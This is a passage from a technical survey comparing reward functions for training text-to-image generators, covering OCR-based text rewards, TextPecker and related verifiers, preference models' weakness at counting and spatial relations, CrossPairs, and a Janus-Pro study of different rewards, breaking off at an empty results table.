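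The best evidence that this works is indirect and comes from Mun and colleagues' EPIC, which turns a prompt into a fixed list of conditions and checks each one with a suitable tool. It counts detected objects and checks spatial relations using boxes, masks and, where needed, estimated depth, which deals with the suitcase under the table. It marks each condition as satisfied, violated or uncertain, so a doubtful detection doesn't have to count as a pass or a fail. EPIC then edits the picture or generates a new one until every condition holds or the budget runs out.

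On GenEval 2, EPIC raised the prompt-level score of FLUX.2-Klein-9B from 34.2% to 71.5%, using about 14 runs of the generator or editor per prompt. Choosing the best of 32 images with a vision-language model reached only 41.6%. Half of GenEval 2's objects are outside COCO, so a detector limited to COCO's 80 categories could hardly have guided improvements this large. However, EPIC uses Qwen3-VL to interpret prompts and decide whether some of the conditions are met, and GenEval 2's standard judge is from the same model family, so the two may share some mistakes.

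EPIC's result shows that detector-based checks can find real errors on a wider range of objects. It doesn't show how often an open-vocabulary detector agrees with people on new pictures, which matters most for a reward. A longer list of nouns won't by itself help a detector separate overlapping giraffes or handle clip art as well as photographs. It may also add errors, because a detector that searches for any phrase it receives can label an ordinary cow a "plastic cow". GenEval's confidence thresholds were fitted to one detector and to pictures from 2023. A new detector needs its own thresholds and human labels, and an old detector needs new ones when the image generators have changed enough.

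## Text rendering: checking an image by reading it

A prompt for a sign that says "OPEN DAILY" contains the exact text that should appear in the image. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can read the sign, and a few lines of code can compare the resulting string with the requested one, whereas GenEval's check depends on whether something looks enough like a giraffe. Anyone who runs the same OCR software on the same image will get the same score. This makes spelling one of the easiest things to check in image generation, although the OCR software is itself a trained neural network.

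### Counting the edits

Text rendering was one of the tasks on which Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts that all describe a sign with some words on it, and 1,000 more for testing. The reward is:

```
r = max( 1 − N_e / N_ref , 0 )
```

N_e is the edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the text in the picture into the requested text. N_ref is the number of characters requested. "OPEN DAILY" has ten, counting the space. If the sign reads "OPEN DALY", one insertion corrects it, so the reward is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A blank sign needs ten insertions and scores 0.

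Like the partial credit for counting, edit distance rewards near misses, and *POCA* (2026), which trains generators to draw text, prefers it to an all-or-nothing check for that reason. But the average reward can overstate how often the whole text is right. Liu and colleagues report that text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, but their "accuracy" is the average reward. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) analysed Flow-GRPO on 200 of the test prompts and found that the average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, while the share of pictures with the whole text right rose from 19% to 64%, a large improvement that still left errors in about a third of them.

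The released code is also more lenient than the formula. It ignores capitals and spaces, and gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in what the text reader returns. POCA's version divides by the length of the longer string instead of the requested one. These differences matter most when the picture contains extra text:

| Text in the picture | Formula above | POCA's version | Released Flow-GRPO code |
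|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN DALY | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| OPEN DAILY SALE | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| OPEN DAILY OPEN DAILY | 0.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Giving a partial match full marks makes sense in a street scene, where other signs shouldn't lower the score for the requested text. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the report on an image generator, describes a similar rule with a newer text reader.

All three versions ignore the shape of the letters as long as the text reader returns the right string. A deformed "OPEN DAILY" that the software still recognises scores 1.0, even if a person would find it ugly or hard to read. Neither the sign's position nor the rest of the picture affects the score. *GDRO* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO, when trained on this reward, tends to make the text larger, bolder and straighter while other parts of the picture disappear.

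### Many small copies of a letter

An earlier OCR reward failed more crudely. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), Choi, Chung and colleagues trained a generator to redraw film-poster lettering in another language, one character at a time. The reward was the probability an OCR model assigned to the requested character. The generator learned to draw several small copies of the character instead of one.

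The paper doesn't explain why small copies scored well, but the text reader used for training may have recognised a small letter more easily than one that filled the frame. The reader used for evaluation had a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues had to shrink each test picture to 25 by 25 pixels because that reader couldn't interpret larger characters.

They answered the hack by multiplying the reward by a penalty on n, the number of characters detected:

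```
R = p(requested character) · e^( −(n − 1) )
```

An image with one letter keeps the full reward, while two letters reduce it to 37% and three to 14%. With the corrected OCR reward, accuracy was 72% for English and 66% for Korean, compared with 45% and 22% without the OCR training stage. However, the same text reader determines n, so a copy too faint for it to detect doesn't reduce the reward. The released Flow-GRPO code has no such penalty, so a generator could repeat the whole phrase without losing any reward, as the last row of the table shows.

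Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, penalise repetition in two ways. Their reward has three terms, all calculated from the output of PaddleOCR:

- **Completeness** is the share of requested words that the text reader finds exactly, with each word weighted by the reader's confidence. If a word appears more than once, its lowest confidence counts.
- **Similarity** gives partial credit for near misses, again weighted by confidence.
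- **The length penalty** compares the letters in the picture with the letters requested, regardless of order, and subtracts up to 0.6.

If the text reader finds "OPEN" with confidence 0.98 and "DAILY" with 0.95, completeness and similarity are both 0.965, and the total is 1.93. If the generator adds a second, fainter "DAILY" with confidence 0.60, completeness falls to 0.79 and the length penalty is 0.13. The total is then at most 1.62, so an extra copy can no longer raise the score.

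Training on this reward raised word accuracy from 55% to 78% on CVTG-2K, a benchmark of pictures with several pieces of text. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the changes to the reward, because Sun and colleagues' ablations vary the training method but not the reward's three terms. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of how well a letter is drawn, since a text reader can assign high confidence to a badly drawn one.

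### Why text readers miss malformed letters

Developers train OCR software to recover the right text from strange fonts, blurred scans and damaged signs. Good OCR software therefore gives the same answer for a clean character and a slightly broken one, but a reward for text rendering needs to tell them apart. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *TextVerifier* where PP-OCRv6, a recent OCR system, assigns a confidence above 0.99 to a clearly wrong Chinese character. They argue that the problem is worse in Chinese than in English. A badly drawn English letter often changes the word the software reads, so the error shows up in the edit distance, but a Chinese character with a missing stroke is usually still read as the intended one.

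*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well existing models notice such faults. Each model had to transcribe the text in a generated picture and mark the malformed characters. An answer counted as correct if the number of marks was close to the annotators' number (for ten malformed characters, 7 to 14 marks would pass). The table gives F1 scores for whole pictures. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

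| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| TextPecker (built on Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The near-zero scores for PP-OCRv5 are not very informative, because an ordinary text-recognition model cannot mark a letter as malformed. The scores for the vision-language models are more informative, because those models were prompted to mark malformed characters and still mostly failed. TextPecker has an advantage on this test because its training data follow the same annotation rules.

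### How TextPecker works

TextPecker is a vision-language model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to transcribe the text in a picture and put a marker in place of each malformed character. The training set has 1.4 million samples, each a whole picture or a marked region of one. For about half of them, OCR software first transcribed pictures from generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, then annotators corrected the transcriptions and marked the malformed characters.

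Annotations alone weren't enough for Chinese, which has over 8,000 characters, each of which can be drawn wrongly in many ways. A version of TextPecker built on InternVL3 and trained only on the annotations became much better at finding malformed Chinese characters, but its recall of Chinese text fell from 92.7% to 84.9%. The researchers therefore wrote a program that makes faulty characters by deleting strokes, swapping them or inserting strokes from other characters. The program also renders correct characters, so that the model doesn't learn to flag every character as faulty. With this synthetic data, recall rose to 96.2%.

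The reward combines a structural score, S_Q, with a score for matching the requested text, S_E:

```
S_Q = 1 − 5 · (malformed characters / all characters in the picture)

S_E = 1 − (edit distances of matched words + unmatched words) / (larger word count)

R = 0.5 · S_Q + 0.5 · S_E
```

Both scores stay between 0 and 1. The program pairs each requested word with the most similar word in the picture, and divides each pair's edit distance by the length of the longer word. Suppose a sign says "OPEN DAILY" with a malformed L, which TextPecker marks. One of nine letters is faulty, so S_Q is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. The marked L also counts as one wrong letter out of the five in "DAILY", which makes S_E 0.9. The total is 0.67, whereas the plain OCR reward would be 1.0 if the text reader still recognised the L.

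The factor of 5 penalises rare faults heavily, so two malformed letters in this sign would reduce S_Q to zero. Unmatched words also lower the reward, so repeating "DAILY" no longer helps. But word order doesn't affect the score, so "DAILY OPEN" gets the full score. TextPecker may also miss some ugly lettering, because it is instructed to mark flawed characters that are unrecognisable, and a crooked but legible letter doesn't clearly qualify.

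### What changed when generators trained on it

Zhu and colleagues trained three generators with Flow-GRPO, once with a plain OCR reward and once with TextPecker, and evaluated them on 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts. They dropped the factor of 5 in the evaluation, so the structural score is the share of characters that TextPecker classifies as well formed.

| Generator | Structure: before | OCR reward | TextPecker | Text match: before | OCR reward | TextPecker |
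|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.265 | 0.462 | 0.506 |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.897 |

The plain OCR reward produced most of the improvement, even in letter shape, which it doesn't measure. This is presumably because badly malformed letters cause misreadings, which the edit distance penalises. TextPecker helped mainly with the faults that remained. It cut the share of malformed characters from 2.4% to 1.2% on FLUX.1-dev and from 4.7% to 2.7% on Qwen-Image's Chinese text.

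These figures come from the same model that supplied the reward, so they could partly reflect a generator that learned to satisfy TextPecker. Scores from the text readers used in existing benchmarks are a more independent check. For FLUX.1-dev, TextPecker beat the OCR reward by 0.845 to 0.754 on one benchmark and by 0.811 to 0.736 on another, and the two were level on a third. For Qwen-Image, the differences were all below 0.01. These results are reasonable evidence that TextPecker improves spelling on a weaker generator, but they don't show that it improves letter shapes, because those text readers have the weakness TextPecker is meant to fix. A human count of malformed letters would be more convincing.

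On CVTG-2K, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium unexpectedly scored lower on TextPecker's text match after training on TextPecker than after training on the OCR reward (0.593 against 0.671), though it scored higher on the benchmark's own accuracy measure (0.596 against 0.513). Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary text readers overrate malformed text. But TextPecker's structural scores for the two versions were almost identical (0.944 and 0.943), so malformed letters don't seem to explain why the two text scores disagree.

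An experiment on FLUX.1-dev changed the reward one part at a time. Replacing plain edit distance with word matching, with the same text reader, raised the text match from 0.602 to 0.644. Replacing the text reader with TextPecker raised it to 0.702, and adding the structural score raised it to 0.719. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from the better matching rule, which required no new model. The structural score added little, probably because the markers already lower the text match.

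Once trained, TextPecker adds little training time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 100 training steps took 5.52 hours instead of 5.40. However, it evaluates only the text. The TextPecker paper says that training on text rewards alone inevitably harms the look of the pictures, and its further runs added PickScore and an aesthetic predictor to the reward.

### Eight yes/no questions

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TextAlign*, published in May 2026, use a vision-language model without any special training in malformed letters. Qwen3.5-9B looks at each picture three times and answers eight yes/no questions about defects:

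| Level | Defects |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | no readable text; badly misshapen characters |
| Words | a missing word; an extra word; a replaced word |
| Characters | a missing character; an extra character; a replaced character |

The reward is the share of questions answered "no defect". "OPEN DALY" is missing a character and scores 7/8. A badly deformed "OPEN DAILY" also scores 7/8, if the model detects the deformation.

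The equal weights have odd consequences. Ten missing words lower the score no more than one does. A blank sign has no readable text and is missing words, so the sign scores 0.75 if the model flags only those two defects. A long sentence with one letter missing, one added and one replaced scores 0.625, although most people would prefer it to a blank sign. Plain edit distance would rank the sentence above the blank sign.

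Only one of the eight questions is about letter shape, and a general vision-language model seems least able to answer that one. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, from the same model family, almost never counted malformed characters correctly. Cui and colleagues' question is easier, since it asks only whether any character is badly distorted, but they would need to check the answers against human labels to show that the question works.

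Training on the reward improved spelling slightly, as measured by a different text reader. The share of pictures with all the right words rose from 16.7% to 20.4% for FLUX.1-dev and from 52.8% to 56.5% for Z-Image-Turbo. Leaving out the three character questions removed the gain in character-level similarity on FLUX.1-dev. User study participants also preferred the trained versions, both for the text and for how well it fitted the picture. The main comparisons don't include a generator trained on plain edit distance, which would show whether asking a nine-billion-parameter model eight questions improves results enough to justify the extra computation.

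### A second judge has its own range

The character-count penalty and Sun and colleagues' confidence weights make fuller use of the existing text reader. TextPecker and TextAlign rely on a vision-language model to judge the lettering. This lets the reward check more, but that model has its own training data and can make different mistakes.

TextPecker was worse at finding malformed characters in extremely stylised lettering (F1 score 0.571) than in ordinary lettering (0.752). Both scores are for pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which wasn't among the generators in TextPecker's training data. Its recall of stylised text was 57.7%, slightly below the 58.8% of the model it was built from. Artistic type often joins strokes or turns letters into pictures on purpose, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a correct version is hard to define. Their program for making faulty characters also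 needs stroke data, which many artistic and proprietary typefaces lack.

Chen and colleagues tested TextPecker on 7,358 Chinese characters from generated pictures, 642 of which annotators had marked as wrong. It found 76.5% of the errors, but only 48% of the characters it flagged were wrong, which means it also flagged about 8% of the correct characters. With the factor of 5 in the structural score, a flawless text would lose about 0.4 on average. False alarms would do little harm if they lowered every score in a GRPO group equally. But if they are more common for decorative lettering, training would push the generator towards plain type.

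TextVerifier, the verifier built by Chen and colleagues, reached an F1 of 0.844 on this test, against 0.590 for TextPecker. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TextPecker, which counts blur and misalignment as faults, while Chen and colleagues were looking for wrongly formed characters. They also had an interest in their own model doing well. The text reader's confidence alone reached 0.526, which suggests that confidence weights catch some malformed characters, even though one such character had a confidence above 0.99.

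TextVerifier does a narrower check than TextPecker. It judges whether a crop correctly draws a particular character by measuring the crop's distance to the nearest of several groups of normal examples of that character. To teach it what errors look like, its training data includes pairs of drawings from an early and a late stage of another generator's training, where the later drawing is usually better. The reward gives TextVerifier's score a weight of 0.8 and ordinary edit distance a weight of 0.2, because perfectly formed characters can still spell the wrong sentence. TextVerifier handles only Chinese and depends on a text reader to find and identify the characters.

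There is little evidence on other scripts. Choi and colleagues collected film posters in Thai, Arabic and Russian, but reported results only for English, Chinese and Korean. TextPecker covers Chinese and English. The generator may also be unable to render a script that the judge can read, and a more careful judge can't help much when nearly every attempt fails in the same way. On long Chinese texts, TextAlign raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 0.0505 to 0.0507 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.022 to 0.028, while Z-Image-Turbo scores 0.90 on the same scale.

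## Whether preference models can count and locate objects

A high ImageReward score for a picture of four giraffes could reflect the four giraffes or only the attractive light. Su and colleagues at Stanford tested preference rewards on what a rule-based reward checks directly: which objects are present, how many there are and where they are. The older rewards did little better than guessing on position and on one of two counting tests. Su and colleagues also argue that training on human preferences weakens the visual abilities of the model a reward is built on, but this is harder to establish.

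### One image, two prompts

Two generated images usually differ in several ways at once. If the picture with the right number of giraffes is also the sharper one, a scorer can pick it without counting. Su and colleagues avoid this by keeping one image and changing the prompt:

```
right answer if   r(image, correct prompt) > r(image, incorrect prompt)
```

Both captions are paired with the same image, so its attractiveness can't decide the result. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced VQAScore, had already used caption-choice tests to check scores of this kind.

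The images and questions come from five existing test sets:

- **Winoground** uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different arrangement, as in "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog".
- **SugarCrepe** starts from captions of COCO photographs. ChatGPT made the incorrect versions by adding, replacing or swapping details.
- **CV-Bench** has multiple-choice questions about spatial relations and counts.
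- **WhatsUp** tests positions, such as "in the top-left" or "A is above B".
- **CountBench** tests counting up to ten.

The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column is a vision-language model without preference training.

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
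| SugarCrepe, added detail | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced detail | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
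| CountBench | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |

The older rewards are good at detecting what is in a picture. ImageReward rejects a caption with an added detail 96.1% of the time and one with a replaced detail 88.4% of the time. The older rewards mostly fail when the right answer depends on how the objects are arranged. All four are within four points of chance on the two position tests.

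Measured counting ability depends heavily on the test. PickScore gets 73.8% on CountBench but 52.8% on CV-Bench's counting questions, so it seems to have some ability to count. Even the vision-language model gets only 70.5% on the CV-Bench questions.

Winoground is also hard for reasons other than vision. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the test requires common sense as well as an understanding of how the words combine. People still do much better than models. *Winoground* (2022) reports them about 50 points ahead of the best models of the time on the official text score, which requires the right caption for both images in a pair. Guessing gets 25% on that stricter score, so results on it can't be compared with the figures in the table.

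In Yu and Lu's measurements, PickScore agreed with GenEval 2 only slightly more often than chance. Its near-chance results on arrangement suggest that much of the disagreement arises because PickScore barely detects the facts that GenEval 2 checks.

### Preferences between captions

Fixing the image removes the effect of its attractiveness, but a scorer may still favour one caption regardless of the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that text-only models beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from earlier tests, because many incorrect captions were ungrammatical or absurd. SugarCrepe's captions are fluent, and they are balanced so that neither plausibility nor grammar reveals the answer. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) confirms that text-only methods fail on it. Winoground guards against this bias differently,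 by making each caption correct for one of two images, so a scorer that always favours the same caption gets exactly half right.

These protections prevent a scorer from doing well without using the image, but a preference for certain captions can still lower the score of a model that does use it. Ordinary preference training doesn't correct such preferences. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score whenever the prompt mentions many objects. The two images in a training pair share a prompt, so both gain 0.5 and the loss doesn't change. The extra 0.5 is also harmless in best-of-n selection and GRPO, which compare images for one prompt. But it can reverse the answer in the fixed-image test, which compares captions for one image.

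A tendency to score longer prompts higher might explain why HPSv3 scores below ImageReward on all three parts of SugarCrepe, despite its much larger base model. When the incorrect caption has an added detail, it is normally the longer one, and Hsieh and colleagues didn't balance the captions for length. If HPSv3 does favor longer prompts, it would lose points here without being any worse at judging images.

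Winoground's pairs allow a cleaner test. For images I₀ and I₁ with correct captions C₀ and C₁, we could ask whether:

```
r(I₀, C₀) + r(I₁, C₁)  >  r(I₀, C₁) + r(I₁, C₀)
```

Each image and each caption appears once on each side, so a general preference for any of them cancels out. Su and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show how much of each model's low score comes from poor vision. Yu and Lu's result already suggests that vision is a large part of the problem for PickScore, because their comparison used a shared prompt, so caption preferences couldn't affect it.

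### Does preference training erode vision?

Su and colleagues compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as its base model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 83.4% on Winoground, and HPSv3 scores 66.9%. HPSv3 also scores 17 to 24 points lower on SugarCrepe. The exception is CountBench, where HPSv3 scores about a point higher. They conclude that preference training caused HPSv3 to lose much of its base model's visual ability.

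But HPSv3's base model seems to be Qwen2-VL-7B, from the generation before Qwen2.5-VL. The HPSv3 paper and the published training configuration both name it. The model page's metadata lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, which may have started the confusion.

If HPSv3 was built on Qwen2-VL, the 16.5-point gap on Winoground reflects both preference training and the difference between two base models. If the newer base is better at these tests, the comparison overstates the erosion. Running the same tests on Qwen2-VL would give the correct figure.

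Su and colleagues' own training runs provide better evidence because their base model is known for certain. They trained the last nine layers of the language network in Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on ImageReward's comparisons. The final column of this table adds their remedy, CrossPairs, described below.

| Test | Qwen3-2B | After preference training | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
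| ImageReward's test of human preferences | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of the eight vision tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Preference training reduced the average by seven points. The losses were mainly on position and arrangement, while counting hardly changed. A second base model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%, again with its largest losses on position. The decline therefore doesn't seem limited to one base model, although SmolVLM2-2.2B is a weaker example of a working reward because it learned preferences poorly (58.4%).

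These runs show that the reward's scores reflect less of the picture than the base model's answers do, but not that the network itself detects less. Su and colleagues scored pictures with each base model by asking whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and taking the probability of "Yes". The reward model's score comes instead from a new output layer, which starts from random weights and is trained only on preference votes. The network may still represent the positions of objects even if the new layer doesn't use them. The attempts to prevent the erosion give this explanation some support.

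### Three remedies that helped little

The first remedy was to change less of the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Su and colleagues tried two sizes of LoRA and also training only the last four layers. All three kept slightly more visual ability than full training of the nine layers, but had somewhat lower preference accuracy, and none came close to the base. Earlier checkpoints did worse on the vision tests than later ones, even though their weights had less time to change. This is hard to reconcile with gradual forgetting, but we would expect it if the output layer had not yet learned to use the network's features.

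They also averaged the weights of the base and the trained model:

```
merged weights = (1 − λ) · base weights + λ · trained weights
```

This method often helps a model keep old skills while it learns new ones, but here no mixture beat the fully trained model on preferences or the base on vision. The vision results were especially poor for small λ, even though the network was then almost identical to the base and should have kept nearly all of its visual ability. The likely problem is the output layer, which came unchanged from the trained model.

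The third method dropped the new output layer and trained the probability of "Yes" directly on the preference votes. The model's vision stayed near the base model's level early in training and declined only slightly later. Preference accuracy was about two points lower than with the usual output layer, which Su and colleagues attribute to the method's limited capacity to fit preferences.

The loss they give may account for some of that. It puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference can't exceed 1, so the model can never predict more than a 73% chance that people prefer one image over the other, even when everyone agrees. Multiplying the difference by a constant would remove the limit, so this method may deserve another try.

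### Why ordinary votes permit a shortcut

Su and colleagues blame the data more than the training method. They split a reward into a(x), the image's average score over all prompts, and m(x, c), whatever depends on the particular prompt. For a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l, ordinary training raises this difference:

```
r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

two images, one prompt:   a(x_w) − a(x_l)  +  m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)
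```

Suppose people prefer a sharp picture of four giraffes to a blurred one of three. A model can fit that vote with a gap of 2 in a(x) and none in m(x, c), in which case it learns to reward sharpness but learns nothing about numbers. More votes of the same kind don't rule out this solution. The instructions to annotators probably add to the problem. Ma and colleagues told their annotators not to judge only by how well the image matched the text, and ImageReward's annotators usually had to rank a more realistic picture above one that matched the prompt better.

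CrossPairs uses the fixed-image test as training data. Each example has one image, a correct prompt c_w and an incorrect prompt c_l. Since a(x) is the same for both, it cancels:

```
one image, two prompts:   m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l)
```

Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs without collecting new votes. They built them from five existing datasets by swapping the attributes of two objects, reversing a relation such as left and right, or changing a count by one. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary comparisons from ImageReward's data, so CrossPairs made up roughly a quarter of the total. Both kinds of pair use the same loss and output layer.

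CrossPairs can also have a shortcut, because m(x, c) includes any preference for a caption that doesn't depend on the image. If a program changes "a cup on a table" to "a cup under a table", a model can often reject the second caption without looking at the image. Learning this shortcut wouldn't harm the reward in normal use, where the images being compared share a prompt, but it would waste some of the training data.

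With CrossPairs, the average on the vision tests returned to 85.3%, and preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%. Counting accuracy rose well above the base model's. The exception was CV-Bench's relations test, where accuracy fell further, from 78.9% to 74.5%, even though two of the five training datasets concern spatial relations.

A little over half of the gain comes from the extra data. When Su and colleagues trained on the same five datasets as ordinary questions and answers, alongside the preference votes, the average rose from 78.4% to 82.2%. The remaining three points, to 85.3%, came from using CrossPairs, which also avoided a one-point loss in preference accuracy.

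### Better images, according to a detector

Su and colleagues report that their reward improves GenEval results by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning, but they don't explain what the averages cover. With 50 candidates per prompt, images chosen by their reward passed GenEval 64.5% of the time for SD-Turbo and 78.1% for FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. The next-best rewards were HPSv3 at 62.4% and CLIP at 75.7%, only 2.1 and 2.4 points behind. The average lead over all seven competing rewards is 4.1 points, so the 4.0% is probably also an average over all of them.

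Leaving out CrossPairs made the reward only marginally worse for selection, and not for every generator or number of candidates. It made a much larger difference in training. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations on Pick-a-Pic prompts with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method. The generator's GenEval score reached 61.5% with the CrossPairs reward. When the same reward model was trained on preferences alone, the score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. This preference-only reward averaged 78.4% on the vision tests, slightly above HPSv3's 76.5%, so a fairly good result on those tests doesn't guarantee a reliable training reward.

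The 61.5% is less impressive in absolute terms, because Liu and colleagues started from 63% with the same generator before any reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues deliberately used settings that produce poor images before training, with only ten denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes a generator follow the prompt more closely. Their experiment is useful for comparing rewards, but it doesn't show that CrossPairs would improve a generator running at its normal settings.

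GenEval scores images with an object detector, which marks some correct images as wrong. The same detector scored the images from every reward, so many of its errors probably affected all the rewards similarly. But the comparison would favour a reward that led the generator towards plain, well-spaced objects, which are easier to detect. On T2I-CompBench, a second benchmark, the CrossPairs reward again had the highest average, with its clearest lead on position and number and no clear lead on colour. That benchmark also scores images with trained models, including a detector for position and number.

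The study included no systematic human evaluation of its generated images. The closest substitute is a test on MJ-Bench, an existing set of generated image pairs in which people had marked the image that better matched the pair's shared prompt. CrossPairs raised the reward's agreement with those labels from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, from 66.1% to 75.0% for counting and from 67.1% to 75.0% for position. This is probably the best evidence that CrossPairs improves how a reward scores generated images, because the test uses no detector and any preference the reward has for certain captions cancels when both images share a prompt. Agreement also rose from 61.5% to 68.4% on actions, which the CrossPairs data didn't target.

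The evidence that the trained generators' images remained attractive is weaker. An aesthetic predictor gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images an average score of 6.42 whether or not the reward had used CrossPairs. For SANA, another open-weight generator, the average was 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without. These differences are small, but the predictor's score is also learned, and it doesn't take the prompt into account. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the prompt was for a flat vector logo on a white background, and the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black. The predictor could still give that portrait a high score.

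## One generator trained on each kind of reward

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues at UCLA trained four copies of Janus-Pro-1B, a small open-weight generator, on the same prompts but with different rewards, which isolates the effect of the reward. The rewards were a preference score, an object detector, a vision-language model's judgement of how well the picture matched the prompt, and the preference score and detector combined. The preference score and the detector pushed the pictures in opposite directions, and none of the four runs eliminated malformed objects.

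### Four training runs

Unlike a diffusion or flow model, Janus-Pro builds a picture patch by patch, choosing each patch from a fixed vocabulary much as a language model chooses words. It computes a probability for each choice, so reinforcement learning doesn't need the noise that Flow-GRPO adds.

Hong and colleagues used the 6,786 prompts that Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had gathered for *T2I-R1*, which trained Janus-Pro with GRPO in groups of eight pictures. Many of the prompts specify objects, colours or positions. Hong and colleagues planned for each run to make three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps.

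The preference score was HPS. Hong and colleagues cite the HPSv2 paper but don't give the exact version they used. It was probably HPS v2.1, a later checkpoint specified in the setup instructions for the *T2I-R1* (2025) code. Both versions are the older scorer built on CLIP, not HPSv3.

The detector was Grounding DINO, which has an open vocabulary. As in GenEval, fixed rules turn the detected boxes into a score. Jiang and colleagues give these rules:

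```
prompt with a position:  0.6 · position score + 0.4 · share of objects found
prompt with a number:    share of objects whose count is exactly right
any other prompt:        share of objects found
```

The position score is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. Otherwise it is the overlap between their boxes. For the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", a picture scores 0.4 if the detector finds both objects but the cup is underneath. Hong and colleagues' version may differ slightly, because one of their examples scores 0.4 for a prompt with two objects and no position, and these rules allow only 0, 0.5 or 1 for such a prompt.

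The third reward, ORM (output reward model), is a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" only if the picture fully matches the prompt. The reward is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Hong and colleagues tracked all three scores during training, along with PickScore, VQAScore, an aesthetic predictor, the DeQA quality score and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that gives each picture an overall grade.

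### Bright colours or plain scenes

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's score and ORM. The pictures had vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, and looked increasingly oversaturated. Objects lost their shape or ended up in the wrong place. The metrics collapsed soon after step 1,200, and Hong and colleagues show this run's curves only up to that point.

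Training on the detector steadily raised the detector's score, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA got worse. The pictures became simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and a flatter look. Training on ORM had much the same effect, even though ORM is a learned score. What a reward measures therefore seems to matter more here than whether it is learned or rule-based.

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend in any run. Each published curve plots a score on only one category of prompt, such as HPS on prompts about objects or the detector's score on prompts about positions, so the curves don't show whether the changes extended to other categories.

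Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that require general knowledge. For example, a picture of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture on realism, aesthetic quality and how well it matches the prompt's meaning. The table includes their additional runs with Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the same generator.

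| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
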